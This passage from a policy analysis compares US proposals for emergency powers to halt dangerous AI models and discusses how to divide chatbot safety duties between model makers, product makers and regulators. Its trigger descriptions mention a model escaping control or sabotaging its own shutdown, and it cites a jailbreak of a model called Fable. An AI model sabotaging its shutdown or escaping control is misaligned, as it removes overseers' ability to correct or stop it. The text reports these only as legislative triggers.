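No public evidence shows that this happened to Anthropic, but secrecy made people wonder whether it had. The Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reported speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic. One of Anthropic's customers did sue, so the Cato Institute probably goes too far when it says a company cannot turn to the courts. But a lawsuit is of limited use when the restriction ends before a judge can rule.

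Rivals could also abuse this power. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asked whether the government could now switch off a model whenever anyone reported a flaw. A company that can get a competitor's product banned for three weeks has a good reason to look for flaws in it.

Adam Thierer, also of R Street, makes a different objection in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks companies would do only what regulators require and stop competing on safety. Some probably would, but many companies' written safety policies are already weak, so a legal minimum would probably lead more companies to improve than to become complacent.

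### Four proposals

Four proposals in Washington would put the power to stop a model into law:

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What the decider must find | Appeal | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | The model is unsafe; the draft concerns catastrophic risks | The government; negotiators have not settled how much power it would have | Not settled | Federal court | Overrides state AI laws |
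| Anthropic's draft | More than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or severely injured, through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping control | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | The danger is foreseeable and imminent | Press accounts don't mention one, but a company could presumably appeal as in other federal cases | Overrides rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
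| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control, such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | The homeland security secretary, after consulting other officials | Such an incident has occurred, and the order is proportionate | A request to the secretary within 48 hours, then a federal appeals court | Accounts of the bill mention no override |
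| FRONTIER Act | An imminent catastrophic risk | The commerce secretary | The model presents such a risk | Accounts of the bill don't describe one | Bars new state duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |

Published accounts of these proposals don't give a legal standard of proof, such as "more likely than not". This omission matters because a judge who needs only a reasonable suspicion of danger will block many more models than one who needs to be nearly certain.

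The Senate draft, from Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, wrote that the main dispute was over who should run the safety tests. The negotiators have also discussed letting the commerce secretary request proof that a company is taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Anthropic's draft would instead put the burden of proof on the government, which would have to show that the model was dangerous.

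Anthropic's draft bill would make a repeat of June very unlikely. Under it, the Commerce Department could have blocked Fable only by persuading a judge that the jailbreak was about to enable an enormous cyberattack, and no other federal agency could have acted instead. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent danger to the department within 72 hours (Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*). Anthropic would benefit from limits on a power the government has just used against it, but the limits would also protect its rivals.

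The AI Kill Switch Act would give the government a power more like a recall than a veto over releases. It would require companies to keep the ability to slow down, restrict or shut down their systems, and fine them up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order (Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*). It applies only if training the system cost more than $100 million in computing and an operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue requirement could exempt a new model for months, because the model would have no revenue from the previous year. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face that prompted the bill.

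None of the four was law in early December 2026. Their prospects differ:

- The Senate negotiators seem not to have published a text. In WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, Cruz said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.
- Anthropic's proposal was still an early, private draft in November, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).
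- The AI Kill Switch Act was in a House committee. Its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)).
- The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). One of its two authors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to keep stricter state laws. She might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

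Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on what a final law should contain or whether it should override state rules. Trump, who could veto a bill, dislikes anything that might hold back the AI industry.

### Courts, criteria and deadlines

People usually answer the Cato Institute's objection by proposing court orders, published criteria and time limits, each of which would address a different part of the problem.

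If officials need a court order to block a release, they have to show their evidence to someone the president can't dismiss. A judge can read secret material in private, so national security is not a good reason to skip this step. Courts can also act quickly. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, and it normally expires within 14 days. But few judges can evaluate a jailbreak themselves, and judges often defer to the government on national security. They would need technical advisers who work for neither side.

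Published criteria would stop officials from blocking a model because its maker does not "cooperate". They would also let other companies check whether their own products had the same fault. But the criteria have to be fairly precise, because a law that let the government block any "unsafe" model would leave officials almost as free as they were in June.

Time limits matter because a short order takes much less evidence to justify than a long one. Suppose that taking a popular chatbot offline costs its users and its maker $150 million a week. Suppose also that the fault officials suspect, if real, would cause $5 billion in harm, all of which the order would prevent. A two-week order costs $300 million, so it is worth issuing if the chance that officials are right is above 6%. A six-month order costs $3.9 billion, which raises the threshold to 78%. Officials could therefore act for two weeks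 on a plausible warning, but should have to produce strong evidence to extend the order. Lutnick's restriction applied "until further notice" and came with no reasons.

The AI Kill Switch Act is weaker on this point. A company can ask the homeland security secretary to reconsider an order, but the secretary is also the one who issued it, and it stays in force during the review. It would be a better safeguard if the order expired after a set period unless a judge renewed it.

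In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thinks the government should also build its expertise before the next emergency. He was writing about the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. That draft would have given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and the power to write rules for auditors. Building expertise seems sensible whatever one thinks of the events of June, because officials who understand a model are less likely to panic over a minor flaw or miss a serious one.

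### What the thresholds leave out

Most harms from consumer products would not trigger these powers. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could not act over Adam Raine's death or Grok's sexualised images of women and children. It also could not act if a chatbot made a million people emotionally dependent.

Changing the death threshold would not solve this, because the draft also restricts the cause of the deaths. Suppose a new chatbot personality contributed to the suicide of one user in 10 million. With a billion users, that would be 100 deaths, about twice the threshold. But the Commerce Department still could not ask a judge to block the release, because the deaths would not involve a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping control.

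The AI Kill Switch Act comes closer, because its trigger of 10 deaths from unintended conduct could perhaps cover a chatbot that encouraged suicide against its maker's wishes. But officials would have to prove that the chatbot caused the deaths, which bereaved families are still trying to do in court. Small companies such as Character.AI would be exempt regardless, because they earn far less than the bill's revenue threshold.

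There are good reasons to keep a national emergency power narrow. The more kinds of harm it covers, the more easily a president could cite one to block a chatbot he dislikes, and a state court can order a change to a companion app without involving the White House. But a federal law about catastrophes could also weaken the state laws that deal with everyday harm. Anthropic's draft would override state rules on outside audits, perhaps including California's new law on chatbots and children, depending on wording that Anthropic has not published. Bullock thinks it is a reasonable compromise for Congress to replace only the state laws on catastrophic risk, and stating that limit in the federal law would remove most of the doubt.

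## Dividing responsibility between companies and regulators

An emergency power over dangerous models would leave others to do most of the work of keeping chatbots safe, which includes setting standards, running tests, looking for harm and paying the people who get hurt. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the legal economist Shavell (1983) asked when society should control a risk with rules that apply before an accident and when it should rely on lawsuits afterwards. He identified four considerations that also help in deciding who should do what for a consumer AI product.

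Suppose a company runs a homework chatbot that 2 million teenagers use. It wants to add Robin, a companion character that remembers for years what each user says. In March a 15-year-old tells Robin that she has stopped eating lunch. In June Robin can ask how she is doing, which might help her, but by then she may also be confiding in Robin instead of her friends. New York will forbid chatbots to pose as friends to minors from January 2027, so suppose the company launches Robin somewhere else.

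### Shavell's four considerations

The first consideration is whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk. If the company does, liability has an advantage, because the company can weigh each precaution against its cost. Robin's maker knows how the memory works and can see how teenagers respond to it, so a regulator that tried to dictate the details would probably get some of them wrong. But a company that has never studied emotional dependence doesn't know the risk either, and it won't learn what to fix from the threat of a lawsuit.

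Shavell (2008) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that lawsuits make use of what victims know about how the harm happened. A girl who finds a fake nude image of herself knows that someone has wronged her, but a boy who has gradually dropped his friends for Robin may not realize he has been wronged. In cases like his, someone else has to look for the harm.

The second consideration is whether the company can pay. If Robin's maker were worth only $30 million, it could not pay for a larger harm. Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem, and Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that it can happen to a well-known chatbot company. Governments can respond by requiring a company to hold a minimum amount of assets, setting safety rules, or making a second party liable if it has some control over the company. The firm that supplies Robin's underlying model might be such a party, because it can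 cut off access.

The third is the chance that anyone will sue. Many families never see the conversations. If only one harmed family in 20 wins its case, courts would have to award 20 times the harm for the company to expect to pay for all the harm it causes. That is $20 million for a $1 million harm, and two such awards would bankrupt Robin's maker. Nobody sues alone over a very small harm. If 200,000 teenagers each lose $100 worth of sleep because of Robin, the harm totals $20 million, but no lawyer will take a $100 case unless a court lets the teenagers sue together.

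Suing over psychological harm is also difficult because many things affect a person's mental health, which makes it hard to prove that a chatbot was the cause (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026).

The fourth factor is administrative cost. According to Shavell, the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. But lawsuits cost money only when someone gets hurt, whereas a regulator that reviews every new feature also pays to review the harmless ones. Suppose chatbot companies introduce 1,000 features a year and each review costs $50,000. Reviewing them all would cost $50 million. If ten features do harm and victims receive $4 million for each, the lawsuits would cost less to run, about $40 million. But reviewing only the 100 riskiest features would cost just $5 million, so the regulator should review features like Robin and skip changes like a new font.

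For Robin, the second and third considerations favour rules, while the company's knowledge and the cost of reviews favour leaving many decisions to the company. Rules and lawsuits can also work together. A rule sets a minimum even for a company that expects never to pay damages, and the threat of a lawsuit encourages a richer company to deal with risks the regulator hasn't noticed. Curl and Rozenshtein add that prevention is more valuable when a harm is fast or irreversible. Suicide is irreversible, although dependence usually develops slowly.

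The balance differs for the other harms. Lawsuits should work better against dangerous advice from a large company's chatbot, because the chat log records the advice. They work badly against an anonymous nudification site, because the victim may not be able to find anyone to sue, even though she knows about the harm.

### Who should do what

The three positions would probably assign the main tasks like this:

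| Task | In-house safety teams | Regulators | Supervised self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the minimum standard | Company | Regulator | Regulator sets a minimum; company adds its own rules |
| Design safeguards | Company | Company, within the rules | Company |
| Test the product | Company | Company and regulator | Company, using required kinds of test |
| Decide to launch | Safety team | Company, unless the regulator objects | Named company official, who reports any overruling |
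| Check the tests | Internal or hired auditors | Regulator | Independent auditors and regulator |
| Monitor use | Company | Company and regulator | Company, with the regulator checking samples |
| Report incidents | Company, if it chooses | Company, by law | Company, by law |
| Order a withdrawal | Safety team | Regulator | Safety team first, then regulator |
| Compensate victims | Company, through the courts | Company, through the courts | Company, through the courts |

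All three would have the company design the safeguards and pay for the harm. David Sacks, for instance, also relies on product liability.

The regulator should set the minimum standard for Robin. It might require Robin to offer crisis help in at least 95% of test conversations in which a teenager mentions self-harm, including conversations that depend on something the teenager said months ago. If the company chose the figure, it could pick one that Robin already met. Supporters of in-house teams could object that regulators choose bad rules, as New York's 12-hour limit on using what minors confide suggests. A standard that specifies the result and lets the company choose the method is less likely to rule out a good design.

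The company should then design the safeguards, because its engineers can adjust the product in ways an official might never think of. They could let Robin remember that a user skips meals but forget romantic conversations, or have it encourage the user to tell a parent. The company should also run the first tests. It can load six months of invented conversations into Robin's memory and study the replies, rather than wait half a year to see how a long friendship turns out. These tests won't reveal everything, because an invented teenager doesn't grow attached to Robin. The regulator should therefore require tests of long friendships but expect to learn more after launch.

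The positions differ most over the launch. The company's head of safety should decide whether to launch Robin, and it should stay switched off until she approves. If the chief executive overrules her, the company should have to tell the regulator that day. The company should also notify the regulator a month before launch, because Robin has users who are minors, offers companionship and has a long memory. China already has a similar rule.

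Some supporters of regulation would prefer that Robin wait for official approval. Waiting would protect teenagers better if the regulator had psychiatrists and engineers who could use the month well. If the regulator had only two overworked lawyers, approval would mostly mean delay, and the company could later cite the approval as evidence that Robin was safe.

Someone other than the safety team should check the tests, preferably an auditor chosen by a public body. The disagreement here may be smaller than it looks, since Sacks also accepts independent audits.

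Only the company can monitor conversations as they happen, so it should do that. It should also decide before launch what would make it stop. For instance, it could promise to switch off Robin's memory for minors if the share of teenagers showing signs of heightened attachment rose from 0.15% to 0.30%, or from 3,000 to 6,000 of its 2 million users. Such a limit is much easier to agree on before Robin becomes popular. The regulator should check a sample of conversations, because a less sensitive detection system would make the problem appear to shrink.

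The law should require companies to report serious incidents to the regulator, because a regulator can notice a pattern that no single company would. Suppose five companies each learn of two teenagers who ran away from home to meet a companion character. Each company might think its two cases were a coincidence, but a regulator that had all ten reports would investigate.

The company should be the first to withdraw a dangerous feature. If it refuses, the regulator should be able to order a short suspension and ask a judge to extend it. Turning off only the memory feature of the homework chatbot Robin for minors would protect them without taking the chatbot away from 2 million teenagers.

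A company should compensate the people it harms, but it is harder to say whether it should still have to pay if it met the official standard. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that the uncertainty created by courts' mistakes can discourage useful innovation. They would let compliance with a safety standard remove liability entirely in some situations and only reduce the penalty in others.

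For Robin, a reduced penalty seems better than full protection from lawsuits because the company will know more than the regulator. Suppose Robin passes the 95% test, but the company's own monitoring finds that attachment has doubled and managers leave the feature on. Full protection would give them no financial reason to act on that finding. A company that met the standard and had no such warning deserves much more leniency.

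### What each company controls

So far we have treated Robin as having one maker, but the chatbot runs on another firm's model. The model maker controls how the model responds to despair, how much it flatters people and whether its safeguards weaken in a long conversation. The product maker writes Robin's personality, builds its memory, checks ages and decides whether to alert parents. Neither can easily do the other's job, because the model maker can't foresee every product built on its model and the product maker can't retrain the model.

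Regulators often concentrate on the company closest to the user. American states have generally paid more attention to uses of AI, such as in employment and healthcare, than to the underlying models, according to PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe*. The EU puts duties on both the company closest to the user and the company that makes the model. California's SB 53 covers only catastrophes, so it would not require the company behind Robin's model to test how the model talks to a lonely teenager.

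### How a weak rule can backfire

A rule that applies only to the product maker can make the product less safe than no rule at all. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, proved this in a mathematical model with two companies. In its simplest version, events happen in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the model maker, the product maker, both or neither.
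2. The companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The model maker builds a model with some level of safety, or walks away.
4. The product maker adds more safety, or walks away. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.
5. The product goes on sale, and a safer product earns more.

Let x be the safety the model maker builds in and y the safety the product maker adds. The product's safety is x + y. Suppose its revenue is also x + y, the companies split it equally, and their costs are x² and y². Their profits are then

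model maker: (x + y)/2 − x²

product maker: (x + y)/2 − y²

Costs rise faster than revenue, so without a rule each company stops at 0.25. Different rules give these results:

| Minimum safety | Model maker builds in | Product maker adds | Final safety | Model maker's profit | Product maker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 for the product maker | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
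| 0.60 for the product maker | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.40 for the model maker | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
| 0.50 for the model maker, 1.00 for the finished product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.40 for the product maker lowers the product's safety from 0.50 to 0.40. The model maker now knows that the product maker must reach 0.40 by itself if necessary. If the model maker contributes nothing, it still gets half the revenue, 0.20, and has no costs, so it earns slightly more than before. It therefore adds 0.25 less safety than it used to, while the product maker adds 0.15 more. The product maker loses most of its profit but still earns something, so it still takes part.

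In this example, a minimum imposed on the product maker changes nothing if it is below 0.375 and makes the product less safe if it is between 0.375 and 0.50. A minimum of 0.60 improves safety but leaves the product maker worse off. A minimum of 0.40 works much better when it applies to the model maker instead.

Laufer and colleagues worked out the case in the last row themselves. Safety doubles, and both companies earn more than they did without a rule. They wouldn't reach this result through an informal promise. If the model maker built in 0.50, the product maker would earn 0.313 by adding only 0.25, more than the 0.250 it would earn by keeping its word. The model maker can foresee that it would be left with 0.125, so it doesn't invest. A rule for both companies removes the temptation to break the promise, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

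The rule for the model maker has to set a high enough minimum. If the model maker had to build in safety of only 0.05 and the finished product had to reach 0.40, the model maker would do only the minimum and safety would still fall to 0.40. In this example, the model maker's minimum has to be above about 0.11 to prevent that.

Laufer and colleagues also proved that rules can backfire in a wider version of the model, in which companies invest in both safety and performance. The main condition is that, without a rule, both companies would have invested something in safety and something in performance. In simulations of 49,686 combinations of rules and revenue shares, some weak rules still backfired when the companies bargained over their shares of the revenue, under all three bargaining methods the researchers tried.

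### How much the model tells us about chatbots

The result is a warning about incentives and does not measure the effects of any real law. Laufer makes this point himself in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, comparing a rule that covers only product makers to a food law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers.

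Several assumptions may make the problem look worse than it is. The model maker in the proofs sells to one product maker, whereas a real one may have thousands of customers, so it probably wouldn't weaken its model for all of them because one state had passed a mild rule on companion apps. It may also use the model in its own chatbot, and it has to worry about its reputation and possible lawsuits, which the mathematical model leaves out.

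Other assumptions may make it look better. In the mathematical model, the product maker can always spend money to make up for missing safety, but Robin's maker may have no way to repair an AI model whose safeguards fail in long conversations. The mathematical model also assumes that buyers pay more for safety, while real teenagers may prefer a more flattering Robin. If buyers paid nothing for safety, neither company would provide any without a rule, so a weak rule could not reduce it.

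The result is also irrelevant when one company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It matters most for small companies that build companion apps on a model rented from another company, and these companies are also the least able to pay for the harm they cause.

For these apps, regulators should set separate standards for the finished product and the model. They also need to know how safe products already are, because a minimum below the current level can backfire. If Robin and its rivals already offered crisis help in 97% of tests, a 95% standard that applied only to product makers might give the model maker a reason to do less.

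### When two companies share a duty

Rules for both companies create a new danger that each will leave the work to the other. Suppose the 15-year-old writes to Robin in September, "I'm going to do what I told you about in March." The message is alarming only to someone who remembers the March conversation. Both companies ran sensible tests, but neither tested a message like this. The model maker tested how its model responds to a crisis, but without Robin's memory. The product maker tested whether Robin remembers accurately, but assumed that the model would handle a crisis.

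Economists often recommend that whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply should pay for it. Garoupa and Dari-Mattiacci (2007), in *Least Cost Avoidance*, warn that this can fail when either of two parties could prevent the accident, a problem they call the "tragedy of common safety". With Robin, the companies might also spend years arguing over which of them could have prevented the harm more cheaply.

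The law can reduce this danger by giving each duty to one company. For Robin, the duties might be:

- The model maker tests the model in long conversations with simulated teenagers and gives every product maker the results, including the failures.
- The model maker gives two weeks' notice before it changes the model, and keeps the old version available during that time.
- The product maker tests Robin with its memory switched on, and repeats the tests whenever the model changes.
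- The product maker monitors teenagers' use and tells the model maker within a day about any serious fault that may come from the model.
- The model maker warns its other customers about that fault and fixes it.

Under this division, the September message is clearly the product maker's responsibility, because only the product maker can test the model and the memory together. If the model maker hasn't supplied its results, the product maker must not launch. A missing report then delays Robin's launch instead of going unnoticed.

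Each company should also name a person responsible for its duties, with the authority to delay a launch or an update.

Lawsuits need a similar rule. If both companies neglected their duties and a teenager came to harm, the court could let her family collect the full amount from either one and leave the companies to divide the cost between themselves. The family would get paid even if Robin's maker went bankrupt. The model maker should not have to pay if it did everything the law required. Otherwise, it might refuse to sell to small companies.

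Regulators can also lose track of who is responsible. In the EU, a national authority would generally supervise Robin, and the AI Office would supervise the model maker. If Robin began encouraging teenagers to skip meals, each office might wait for the other to investigate. One of them should have the duty to open the case within a few days, even if the other supervises the company that turns out to be at fault.
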